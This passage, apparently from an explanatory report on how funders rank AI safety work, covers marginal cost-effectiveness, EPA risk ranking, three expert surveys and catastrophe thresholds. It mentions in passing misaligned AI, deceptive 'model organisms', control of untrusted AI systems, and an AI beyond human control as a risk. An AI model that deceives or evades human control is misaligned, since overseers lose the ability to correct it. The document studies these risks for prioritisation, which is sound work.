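| Consumer assistants | $500m | 20 | 1 | 2 | 40 |

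Agents inside AI companies rank highest on scale and neglectedness, but third overall because it is so hard to make progress on them. An argument that a problem is huge and neglected is therefore incomplete unless it also considers how tractable the problem is.

The last column has to match the marginal benefits, because the calculation started from them. Suppose current spending on agents inside AI companies were $80 million, and the next $10 million still removed 0.5% of the chance of disaster. Neglectedness would halve and solvability would double, so the answer would stay at 50 deaths. Neglectedness is useful evidence only if you don't already know what the next grant would do.

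A common mistake here is to count neglectedness twice. An expert's estimate of the effect of an extra $10 million should already allow for the work other people are doing, so giving neglected areas a further bonus would penalise crowded ones again. Multiplying the final column of the table by the percentage increase once more would put agents inside AI companies first, with a score of 1,250 against 1,000 for clinical advice, even though $10 million spent on clinical advice averts twice as many deaths.

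80,000 Hours used to score the solvability of problems qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the switch to estimating the effect of doubling resources. Doubling might reduce the damage by 10% to 100% when progress on a problem is easy, but solve only another 1% of the problem when progress is slow.

The new definition is clearer, but it can understate the value of a small grant. In the invented example, doubling the $100 million spent on clinical advice would prevent about 200 deaths, or 40% of the problem. An even split across the ten extra $10 million grants would be 20 deaths prevented per grant, but the first grant would prevent 100 because most of the gain comes early.

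To make the arithmetic easier, 80,000 Hours also has guidelines for scoring the three factors on a logarithmic scale and adding the scores. Unlike adding severity levels, this is valid, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. But if each point represents a factor of ten, a problem scored two points too high will look 100 times better than it is. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection*, 80,000 Hours urges caution in interpreting the results.

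Even a correct score for a whole problem is a poor guide to a particular grant. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's methods, warns that areas with low scores may contain outstanding opportunities and areas with high scores may contain many ineffective projects. Scoring problems helps a funder decide where to look, but someone still has to compare the projects.

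### Rising returns and indivisible projects

Ranking by the benefit of the next dollar becomes less reliable when spending more makes the next dollar more effective. Suppose that deaths averted rise with the square of spending in each of two areas, so that $10 million would avert 10 deaths and $20 million would avert 40. A funder who divides $20 million equally between the areas averts only 20 deaths, while spending it all in either one would avert 40. The equal split meets the test of equal marginal returns, because the last dollar does the same good in both areas, but it is the worst possible division of the money.

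Some work achieves almost nothing until it reaches a certain scale. Protecting nine of the ten routes for stealing an AI model may do little good if thieves can use the tenth. If protecting all ten costs $30 million and averts 200 deaths, while doing less averts none, a funder who considers only the effect of the next $10 million would never begin. But once others have paid the first $20 million, the next $10 million averts all 200 deaths. In that case, the best place for another grant is the area that has already attracted the most money, which a ranking by neglectedness would put last.

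Ranking by cost-effectiveness can also fail when a large project must be funded in full or not at all. Suppose a national body for investigating AI accidents would cost $40 million, with no smaller version possible, and would avert 300 deaths on top of anything the other grants achieve. That is 75 deaths averted per $10 million, so the body ranks below the first grant for clinical advice and above everything else.

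A funder with $40 million who starts at the top of that list pays $10 million for clinical advice and can no longer afford the investigation body. Spending the other $30 million as well as possible brings the total to 260 deaths averted. Skipping clinical advice and funding the investigation body would avert 300. A funder with $50 million can pay for both and avert 400 deaths.

Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a traveller choosing what to pack in a bag of limited size. The funder can solve it reliably by comparing whole packages of projects that fit the budget. When there are too many packages to check, the funder can work down the list by cost-effectiveness and compare the total harm averted with that of the best single project. The better of these two options always averts at least half as much harm as the best possible package.

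### The "worst things first" dispute

US environmental regulators spent years arguing about whether to tackle the largest risks first. Al Alm, a former deputy administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency, recounted the argument in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991). In the early 1970s the public, Congress and most experts broadly agreed on what needed cleaning up. By 1984 the agency's duties had outgrown its budget, and an expansion of its hazardous waste programme forced Alm to make choices with very little analysis. He then ordered a study of how the agency could set priorities by risk.

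The eventual result was *Unfinished Business*, an internal report the agency released in 1987. Senior staff ranked environmental problems separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and "welfare" effects such as economic loss, because there was no accepted way to add them together. They found that the agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than estimated risk.

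William Reilly, who took over the agency in 1989, asked its Science Advisory Board to review that work. The board's report, *Reducing Risk*, put indoor air pollution among the high risks to human health and oil spills among the low risks to ecosystems. In public polls, by contrast, more people rated hazardous waste sites very serious than any other problem, and indoor air pollution ranked near the bottom.

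Supporters of the new approach often described it as dealing with the worst risks first. Senator Steve Symms compared it to repaying the loan with the highest interest rate first, but his comparison supports ranking risks by the benefit of the next dollar spent on them. An interest rate is the saving per dollar repaid, so the loan to repay first may be the smallest one.

The board's advice was closer to Symms's loans than to the slogan, since it recommended that the agency look for "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction". Alm explained that a moderately high risk might be cheap to reduce, while reducing a higher one could be less feasible and much more expensive. Paul Deisler, a retired Shell official who favoured ranking risks, also insisted that a ranked list of risks was not a list of priorities.

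The strongest argument for setting priorities was scarcity. New York Law Journal's *Comparative Risk Assessment in New York* (1996) gives it as one of the two main reasons for comparing environmental risks. John Graham, then director of Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, added that every environmental problem had its own supporters in Congress, the press and industry. Without a comparison, each group could ask for more money separately, often with little scrutiny.

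Lawrie Mott of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, rejected the idea that the agency had to choose. She predicted that a few problems at the top of the list would get attention while the rest were neglected, and argued that society should find more money if current resources were inadequate. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News (1994) was similarly sceptical of experts who had suddenly begun citing scarcity as a reason for risk assessment.

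Mott was right that a budget is a political choice, but a larger budget still has to be allocated, and the equal-marginal-return rule applies to budgets of any size. The rule can even help her case by showing what the best unfunded work would achieve.

Her fear that some problems would suffer was more reasonable if officials used the rankings to cut existing programmes. Frank Mirer, who ran the United Auto Workers' health and safety department, had the same worry. According to EPA Journal, the teams that ranked environmental risks typically considered only the risks that remained after current controls. A low rank could therefore mean that a programme was working well, as in the drinking water example, and was no reason to cut it.

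Other objections were about what the agency should value. The philosopher Mark Sagoff pointed out that between 1987 and 1989 lightning had killed more than 200 Americans, while terrorist attacks in the United States had killed or injured nobody. People still worried more about terrorism, and Sagoff thought they had good reason, because terrorism expresses contempt for the principles of civil life. He believed negligent handling of hazardous waste similarly deserved a stronger response than the damage alone would justify. This is an argument for a different objective, and anyone who accepts it can still ask where the next dollar would do the most to prevent the wrongs they care about.

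Bernard Goldstein, who led a National Academy of Sciences committee on risk assessment, worried that risk ranking would favour problems that people could already measure. His example was a quick laboratory test that manufacturers can use to identify chemicals likely to cause mutations. A company can drop such a chemical before anyone is exposed, and the harm the chemical would have done never appears in a risk ranking. This is a serious objection to ranking by measured harm. Ranking by marginal benefit can include prevention, but only if somebody estimates harms that haven't happened yet.

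The numbers were also in doubt. Mirer called the record of estimating the costs of environmental protection an "abject failure". Adam Finkel, a researcher at the think tank Resources for the Future, examined a claim that a natural toxin in peanut butter was 18 times as dangerous as a chemical residue in apple juice. After accounting for some of the uncertainty, he could say with 90% confidence only that the peanut butter was between 300 times more dangerous than the apple juice and 30 times less dangerous. There was a one in three chance that the apple juice was the greater risk.

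Finkel wanted to keep risk assessment but have analysts report their uncertainty. He thought that even the best ranking would be useless unless the agency also controlled small risks whenever the solution was cheap. He and Dominic Golding later edited *Worst Things First?*, a collection of papers from a November 1992 conference in Annapolis. More than a third of the book is about three alternatives to the agency's approach.

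### What AI companies would fund anyway

The marginal benefits in the invented example assume that nobody else would pay for the same work. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the makers of clinical AI would do the clinical work anyway, at the same time and to the same standard. The funder's $10 million then averts an expected 30 deaths instead of 100, and clinical advice falls from first place to last. Any chance above 40% is enough to put critical infrastructure ahead of it.

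When a grant replaces money that somebody else would have spent, economists call it crowding out. The grant may keep some of its benefit if the company uses its savings well. If the makers of clinical AI would put the $10 million they saved into other safety work that averted 20 deaths, the grant would avert an expected 44 deaths. If they spent it on advertising, the figure would stay at 30.

Funders therefore need to know what AI companies are likely to do without them. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to the research approach that fitted it best.

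Of these papers, 39% were about better ways to train AI systems using human feedback, and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand a model's reasoning from its internal workings. Another 13% were about robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unusual situations, and 11% were about safety evaluations. None were about multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks that arise when AI systems interact, or about techniques for controlling AI systems that might be misaligned.

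A count of papers misses any research that companies keep secret, to protect a commercial advantage or avoid helping attackers, or don't bother to write up. So Delaney and colleagues also considered whether research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training with human feedback, for example, is commercially attractive because it makes chatbots more helpful as well as less offensive.

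They identified three approaches that had few or no papers and that companies seemed unlikely to gain much more reason to pursue:

- Multi-agent safety.
- Safety by design, which aims to build systems that are intrinsically safe, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave.
- Model organisms of misalignment, which are simple demonstrations of deception or other worrying behaviour that researchers can use to test safety techniques.

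Progress on these might be slow without money or work from governments, charities or universities. The list omits the control of untrusted AI systems despite the lack of company papers on it, so such a lack was not enough to make an approach a good candidate for outside funding.

The broad categories can also hide neglected work. Human feedback was the most popular approach, but it included "debate", in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person judges between them. Delaney and colleagues thought debate was too undeveloped to help with current products, which gave companies less reputational benefit from working on it. A funder who avoided the whole category because companies were already working on it could miss an area where outside money would make a difference.

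Research that companies neglect is also not necessarily valuable. Delaney and colleagues did not assess how promising each approach was, whether it might cause harm or which institutions were best placed to pursue it. They intended their findings to help funders avoid duplicating the companies' work and support different approaches. Of the three factors, their findings provide evidence only about neglectedness, so scale and solvability have to be estimated separately.

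The data end in July 2024, and new products or regulations could have changed what companies consider worth funding since then. A foundation deciding in late 2026 should treat the figures as historical and ask companies about their current plans. Companies have a reason to understate those plans if doing so might win them a grant. The foundation could reduce that problem by making the grant conditional on the company maintaining its own safety spending.

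## How expert rankings change with the measure

The figures in the invented example produced a different order for each objective. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, experts scored AI risks or safety work on more than one measure, and the order also changed with the measure. Part of the change came from the experts' opinions and part from how the researchers turned those opinions into numbers.

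### Important projects and cost-effective projects

Gekker and colleagues started with five interviews, which helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects on AI security. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society suggested more projects and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. The final list had 68. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, counting organisational complexity and the need for coordination as well as money. Two researchers then searched for existing work on each project, ignoring anything too small to make substantial progress, such as student projects. The study combined the three results as follows:

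cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" represents the new project. If three groups are already doing the work, the new project would be the fourth, and the formula assigns it a quarter of the value. This roughly accounts for what would happen without the new project.

The table shows eight of the projects. The last column divides importance by cost-effectiveness, which recovers the bottom half of the formula.

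| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | 260 |
| Sharing threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 | 330 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | roughly 2,000 |
| Security assessments and audits | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | 39 |
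| Specifications for red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 | 14 |
| Incident response guidance | 11.50 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | 4 |

Experts ranked a deterrence strategy first for importance. The strategy would make clear how the US government would respond, for example with sanctions, if another country stole or sabotaged AI assets. Experts ranked the resource hub, an open collection of guidance and training materials, first for cost-effectiveness, even though its importance score was less than a fifth of the deterrence strategy's.

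By these scores, only one project, security assessments and audits, is in the top ten on both measures. It came eighth for importance and second for cost-effectiveness.

The two lists in the body of the paper look different because Gekker and colleagues merged three projects on sharing information and filled the gaps with lower-ranked projects. They have two entries in common, information sharing and the risk management framework for AI agents. Assessments and audits appear only on the importance list, so a reader of only the cost-effectiveness list would miss the project with the second-highest score.

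The denominator of the formula largely determines the cost-effectiveness ranking. Gekker and colleagues give scores for 20 of the 68 projects. Across those 20, importance varies about fivefold, while the denominator varies several hundredfold. The 11 most cost-effective projects also have the 11 smallest denominators, so one could identify them without asking experts about importance. The contrast is probably weaker across all 68 projects, because most of these 20 were included for doing very well on one measure or the other.

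Effort can reasonably have a large effect on the ranking, since a project that takes 100 times as much effort as another should have to achieve 100 times as much to rank equally. But the ranking then depends mainly on seven people's effort ratings and a count of existing work. The paper doesn't report these separately, so a reader can't tell how much of confidential computing's poor score is due to its difficulty and how much to the number of groups already working on it. A funder with unusual expertise in secure hardware would care about the difference.

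Missing an existing effort distorts the cost-effectiveness score most for neglected projects. Gekker and colleagues could not count confidential work at companies and governments, although they made informal inquiries to find some of it. If a project seems to have no existing efforts but one company is secretly working on it, its score is twice as high as it should be. Missing one effort out of 20 would raise the score by only 5%.

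The formula also makes the crude assumption that each effort contributes equally. A second resource hub might add almost nothing to the first, but the formula would give it half the value. Ten groups working on different parts of a secure computer might all be necessary, but the formula would give each a tenth. If the workshop experts had already given projects lower scores because other people were doing them, the formula would count neglectedness twice.

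### What a rating of 5 is worth

Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted them to a new scale, on which 1 became −10, 2 became 0, 3 became 1, 4 became 10 and 5 became 100. They based these values on the wording of the scoring guide they had given the experts.

Averaging severity levels in the Delphi study is a problem because it treats every step on the five-point scale as equal. The new scale addresses this by specifying how much larger one step is than another. However, a single 5 now counts as much as ten 4s, so the ranking depends heavily on how many experts gave a 5.

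The averages and standard deviations (how spread out the ratings are) are enough to work out what the experts answered for some projects.

| Project | Ratings | Average from 1 to 5 | Average on the new scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | Four 5s, two 4s, two 3s, one 2 | 4.00 | 46.89 |
| Confidential computing | Four 5s, seven 4s | 4.36 | 42.73 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 5s, 4s and 3s in the ratio 2:3:2 | 4.00 | 33.14 |
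| Resource hub | One 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s, one 1 | 2.75 | 8.75 |

On the original scale, confidential computing has a higher average rating than the deterrence strategy, and no expert rated confidential computing below 4. The new scale, on which a 5 is worth 100 points, reverses the order because four of nine experts gave the deterrence strategy a 5, compared with four of 11 for confidential computing. The two projects would tie if a 5 were worth 48.5 points. The deterrence strategy and the risk management framework have the same average on the original scale, but the new scale ranks the deterrence strategy first and the framework eleventh.

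With so few experts, one answer can change a project's rank a lot. If one of the four experts who gave the deterrence strategy a 5 had given it a 4, the strategy would have dropped from first place to seventh.

The resource hub's result is even more sensitive to a single rating. Its 12 ratings add up to 105 points on the new scale, and 100 of those points come from one expert. If that person had answered 4, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness about 0.33. The hub would then have missed the top ten instead of ranking as the most cost-effective project in the study. Gekker and colleagues warn that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the results sensitive to individual judgments.

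The hub would still have scored above the deterrence strategy's 0.18, and it would also have ranked higher if the study had simply averaged the original ratings. So a funder can trust the hub's lead over the deterrence strategy more than the hub's first place, provided the estimates of effort and existing work are roughly right.

Some of the authors had a financial interest in the results. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of them own shares in it. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure statement says the paper's recommendations could expand the market for both companies. It lists security audits and red-teaming specifications, which ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness, among the recommendations that match Irregular's services.

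The research organisation RAND, where several other authors work, arranged a review to manage these conflicts of interest. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations might affect. They read the full disclosure before starting, and RAND asked them to check whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could favour the authors' interests.

That is a useful safeguard, and most of the ratings came from people the author team didn't control. But Irregular's researchers helped design the method, and even a technical choice like the value assigned to a rating of 5 can determine which project ranks first. Publishing the effort ratings and the counts of existing work would let outsiders test those choices.

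### Multiplying importance by tractability

O'Brien and colleagues used a simpler formula in their survey of technical research topics. They multiplied each topic's average ratings for importance and tractability to get a "promise" score out of 25. For importance, experts rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving the topic's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. For tractability, they used the same scale to rate how far they agreed that an additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

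| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new AI capabilities | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 12 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |

Access control, which limits who can use a system and how, tied for third in importance among the 76 topics with enough ratings to rank. It fell to 44th for promise because the experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much. The survey's summary lists it as one of eight topics that are important but not tractable at that scale, although the table of such topics lists nine.

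Understanding how language models reason is on that list too, but it is also one of the survey's 15 "most promising" topics. O'Brien and colleagues say that those 15 had to average at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two of them average below 4 for tractability. Applying the rule strictly would replace those two with research on transparency and communication protocols and research on aligning AI with a plurality of values.

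Confidential computing appears in both studies, and both groups of experts thought it was important. It scores 74% as high as the top topic in the survey, but less than 1% as high as the resource hub in the security study. Much of that gap comes from the different scales, although the comparison isn't exact because the studies define their projects differently and the survey doesn't divide by the number of existing efforts.

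A five-point scale limits how much a problem's difficulty can affect its ranking. The highest average tractability in the survey is 4.33 and the lowest is 2.33, so no topic can count as twice as tractable as another. In reality, $10 million might solve half of one problem and a thousandth of another.

The experts also rated how strongly they agreed that solving a problem would "significantly" reduce the risk of severe harm, rather than estimating the size of the reduction. Two experts could both strongly agree while one expected a 5% reduction and the other 50%.

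Even the numbers used for the rating scale can change the ranking. Understanding how language models reason has a promise score of 17.5, just ahead of research on evaluation methods at 17.4. If the same answers had been scored from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the promise scores would have been 10.00 and 10.06, and their order would have reversed.

The small samples are a bigger problem for anyone choosing between topics near the top. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and received answers from 53, who each rated about five topics on average. Only three of them rated the importance of forecasting new capabilities, which came first overall. If one of those three had answered 4 instead of 5, the topic would have come third.

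The ratings for some lower-ranked topics are better supported. Research on detecting hidden AI capabilities came sixth, but sixteen experts rated it, and their answers varied less than those for any other topic the survey lists by level of agreement. Nine people rated monitoring AI agents, and they also disagreed little. A cautious funder could reasonably prefer either topic to the one ranked first.

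An average can also hide a split among experts. Twelve experts rated work on AI systems that researchers could formally verify as safe, and gave it moderate average scores of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, but this topic had the greatest disagreement in the survey. A funder would learn more by asking the two sides for their reasons than by acting on the average.

The survey dropped 29 topics that had too few ratings, including every topic in its fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy categories. Their absence from the ranking therefore does not indicate how valuable they are.

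Recruitment may also have affected the results. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers on each topic, then asked respondents to rate areas they knew about. Many were probably rating their own field, and the team could not check for bias towards it because the answers were anonymous.

The answers also date from December 2024 to March 2025. Tractability at a given budget can change quickly as other funders enter a field and AI tools improve, so a funder in late 2026 would need new estimates.

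### What mitigations remove and what they leave

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues also included a mitigation scenario, in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks. Comparing this scenario with business as usual gives three more ways to rank the risks. The paper's text gives enough figures to make the comparison for five of the risks.

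| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Percentage points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | About 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | About 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | About 39% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% | 8 | About 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | About 58% |

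Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tie for first by percentage points removed. By share removed, competitive dynamics is clearly first and power centralisation is last, but the figures are rounded, so the three risks in between are too close to separate. By the remaining chance of catastrophe, dangerous capabilities and weapons tie for first and competitive dynamics falls to last.

Each order could be useful for a different decision. The percentage points removed are the closest measure to harm averted, because they estimate how much the whole set of mitigations would lower the chance of a catastrophe. A government deciding whether to start those mitigations would want this number. The remaining chance matters more to someone who expects the ordinary measures to happen anyway and wants to know where they will fall short.

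Environmental harm ranks higher when risks are judged by what remains after mitigation. It isn't among the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, but experts put its chance of catastrophe after mitigation at 12%, tied for the highest of all 24 risks. The figure for inequality and unemployment is 11%. The environmental estimate comes from only 34 experts, one of whom expected data centres and large models to keep consuming energy and straining resources.

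Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the points removed as a measure of tractability. Experts may think the risks with the largest reductions are easier to deal with, or that work on them is already under way. A risk that starts high also has more room to fall. The study's data are not enough to separate these explanations.

The risks' starting levels could explain much of the variation in their reported reductions. If mitigations cut every risk by 45%, dangerous capabilities would fall by 9.7 points, weapons by 9.5, power centralisation by 8.1, misaligned AI by 7.7 and competitive dynamics by 7.5. The reported reductions for the first four are within about a point of these figures, but the reduction for competitive dynamics is about two points larger than expected.

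Even that result might come from the scenario's wording. In the scenario, organisations and governments make sensible efforts, which already removes part of the race between them. The experts may have been describing what would happen if the race slowed down, without thinking that slowing it would be easy.

Saeri and colleagues kept the scenario description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would influence the answers without meaning much to the experts. As a result, one expert may have imagined mandatory safety testing while another imagined voluntary guidelines, and nobody knows what either would cost. The results therefore cannot show where the next $10 million would do the most good.

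Measured by average severity, mitigations seem to reduce all 24 risks by similar amounts, with falls of 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The differences are clearer in the chance of catastrophe, which fell by 58% for competitive dynamics and 39% for power centralisation.

### Ranking safety benchmarks by the harm they address

The same kind of calculation can rank the tools that researchers use to study AI risks. In November 2024, a small group of researchers tried this informally for safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do or how they behave. For each risk, they multiplied an estimate of its probability by an estimate of its severity. They then judged how well existing benchmarks covered the risk, from 0 to 10, and multiplied its expected severity by the gap:

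need for a new benchmark = expected severity × (10 − coverage)

| Risk | Expected severity | Coverage | Need for a new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of human control | 30 | 7 | 90 |
| Echo chambers in online news | 22.5 | 0 | 225 |
| Easier access to weapons of mass destruction | 22.5 | 8 | 45 |
| Concentration of power | 13 | 0 | 130 |

Loss of control had the highest expected severity of any risk in the experts' summary table, but echo chambers ranked first in need for new benchmarks. Weapons of mass destruction had the same expected severity as echo chambers but only a fifth of the need for new benchmarks, because the experts thought existing tests covered weapons well.

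The severity figures describe a median case for each risk, so they leave out much of the harm from rare disasters. Such disasters could account for most of the expected harm from weapons of mass destruction.

The formula also measures only the size of the gap, not what a new benchmark would cost, whether anybody could build a good one or whether a company would act on a bad result. Concentration of power ranks second in the summary table because it has no benchmark, yet the table's entry for existing tests describes that risk as "unassessable". A risk that no test could measure would get the highest score possible at its level of severity, even though spending money on a benchmark for it would achieve nothing.

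## Ranking by the chance of catastrophe

People who think expected harm gives disasters too little weight can choose from at least three other objectives. They can try to lower the probability that harm crosses a catastrophe threshold, lower the average harm in the worst cases, or keep every risk below a level that society will tolerate.

### The probability of crossing a threshold

Suppose a funder calls an outcome catastrophic if one setting causes at least 10,000 deaths over the five years. The table below shows the chance of that in the invented example and by how many percentage points the next $10 million would lower it. It also shows both figures for a threshold of 1 million deaths.

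| Deployment setting | Chance of 10,000 deaths or more | Reduction from $10 million | Chance of 1 million deaths or more | Reduction from $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | 3% | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents inside AI companies | 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| Consumer assistants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinical advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower threshold, money spent on critical infrastructure does 120 times as much good as money spent on agents inside AI companies. With the higher threshold, only spending on the company agents has any value, because the worst infrastructure disaster kills 100,000 people, too few to meet that threshold. Spending on clinical advice, which ranked first by marginal benefit, has no value under either threshold.

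Like the top severity level in the Delphi study, the threshold has no upper limit, so infrastructure would still come first if its disaster killed 10,000 people and the agent disaster killed everybody.

### The average harm in the worst cases

Financial risk managers often use a measure called conditional value at risk, which does take account of how bad the worst outcomes are. It is the average harm in the worst 1% of possible futures, or in whatever other share the analyst chooses. For a share α:

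average harm in the worst cases = (p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …) ÷ α

The sum starts with the most harmful outcome and stops once the probabilities add up to α. For agents inside AI companies, the worst 1% of futures consists of a 0.1% chance of 10 million deaths and a 0.9% chance of none, so the average is 1 million deaths. The infrastructure disaster has a 3% chance, so it fills the entire worst 1%, and the average is 100,000 deaths.

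| Deployment setting | Average deaths, worst 1% | Reduction from $10 million | Average deaths, worst 5% | Reduction from $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents inside AI companies | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Critical infrastructure | 100,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 1,200 |
| Consumer assistants | 2,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Clinical advice | 500 | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Critical infrastructure scores zero because this measure covers only the worst 1% of outcomes. After the grant, the chance of disaster is 2.94%, so disasters still fill that 1%. The chance would have to fall below 1% before the measure showed any improvement. If the funder looks at the worst 5% instead, infrastructure becomes the best place for the money. There is no obvious reason to prefer 1% to 5%, so anyone using this measure should try several values.

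### Tolerable levels of risk

Regulators in many dangerous industries set a limit on risk and require companies to stay within it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes several of these limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. That is one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025).

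*Affirmative safety* (2024) explains that the American nuclear regulator requires reactor designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The regulator also sets a separate limit on deaths: the risk of dying from a reactor accident must stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that the public faces.

Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means paying for further safety measures unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Operators cannot use cost to justify exceeding the upper limit.

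We can apply the British limits to the invented example if we know how many people share each risk. Suppose agents inside AI companies endanger 10 million people equally. Each person's chance of being killed is then 1 in 5,000 per year, twice the upper limit. If consumer assistants also have 10 million users, each user's risk is 1 in 25,000 per year, in the middle band. If only 1 million patients receive the clinical advice, each patient's risk is 1 in 10,000 per year, at the upper limit. Clinical advice kills a quarter as many people as consumer assistants, but each patient is in more danger than each user.

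A government can limit individual risk, which is one person's chance of dying in a year, or societal risk, which is the chance of a single event that kills many people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. If a government allowed each deployment setting at most a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people in five years, critical infrastructure would break the rule. Agents inside AI companies would meet it, although they failed the British limits on individual risk.

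More spending may not be enough to meet a limit on the chance of disaster. If each additional $10 million for infrastructure does half as much as the previous $10 million, even an unlimited budget would only lower that chance from 3% to 2.88%. To meet a limit below that, the operators of power grids and water systems would have to use fewer agents or use them for less dangerous work.

### Why catastrophes might deserve priority

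The argument for these objectives begins with the possibility that a disaster could be irreversible. After most accidents, survivors can repair the damage, compensate the victims and change the rules. Aviation became very safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. A disaster that destroyed governments, or put an AI system permanently beyond human control, might leave nobody able to make such corrections.

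The next premise is that harm therefore grows faster than the immediate death toll. Suppose the agent disaster killed 10 million people within five years and another 40 million over the following twenty because food supplies had collapsed. The five-year figures would miss four-fifths of the deaths. This is a good reason to take large disasters more seriously, but a funder can also account for it without a new objective by counting the later deaths, which would raise expected harm from 10,000 to 50,000 deaths. A threshold is more useful when nobody can estimate the later harm and a funder needs a rough way to allow for it.

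The argument also supports a much higher threshold than those in common use. The world recovered from the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. Losing the ability to recover could justify special treatment for an existential catastrophe, particularly if future generations count, but it is a weak reason to set the threshold at 10,000 deaths or a $100 billion loss.

This approach also assumes that people can agree more easily on what to avoid than on what to achieve. A libertarian and a socialist may disagree about almost every use of AI and still both want to prevent an engineered pandemic. This makes catastrophe thresholds attractive for treaties and for regulation that has to survive a change of government.

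But the agreement may not extend to how much to give up to reduce the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that anyone setting an acceptable level of risk must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should matter and how to handle uncertainty. Two governments could agree on the need to prevent pandemics and still disagree about whether to delay a useful medical model by a year.

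A more practical argument for setting a limit in advance is that a company with a profitable product ready for release has a strong incentive to persuade itself that the remaining risk is acceptable. A fixed limit makes that harder. But the company can still persuade itself that the risk is below the limit, and Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates.

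### Harm below the threshold

A funder who sets the threshold at 10,000 deaths would rather spend $10 million to lower the chance of the agent disaster by 0.0005 percentage points than to save 100 hospital patients. The funder would also treat 9,999 deaths as no worse than none.

Real safety policies have similar gaps. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk, but experts in the Delphi study ranked deliberate disinformation and influence third among their concerns.

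One reply is that a catastrophe policy doesn't have to cover everything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals only with catastrophic risks, and the company says its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. That is reasonable as long as the other work has its own budget. If both kinds of work compete for the same money, somebody has to decide how many deaths from smaller harms to accept in exchange for a lower chance of catastrophe.

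A funder can make that decision openly by giving extra weight to deaths in disasters, without ignoring other deaths. In the example, the next $10 million would avert 100 expected deaths if spent on clinical advice, 60 if spent on infrastructure and 50 if spent on agents inside AI companies. If the funder counts each disaster death as more than 1.67 ordinary deaths, infrastructure ranks above clinical advice. The company agents rank above clinical advice at a weight above 2, but always rank below infrastructure. A weight of 1.67 is easier to debate than a rule that gives no weight to the first 9,999 deaths.

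### Where to draw the line

Published definitions of severe or catastrophic harm vary widely. The table compares four, including the one in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The wording of OpenAI's definition comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

| Definition | People harmed | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| California's act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident |
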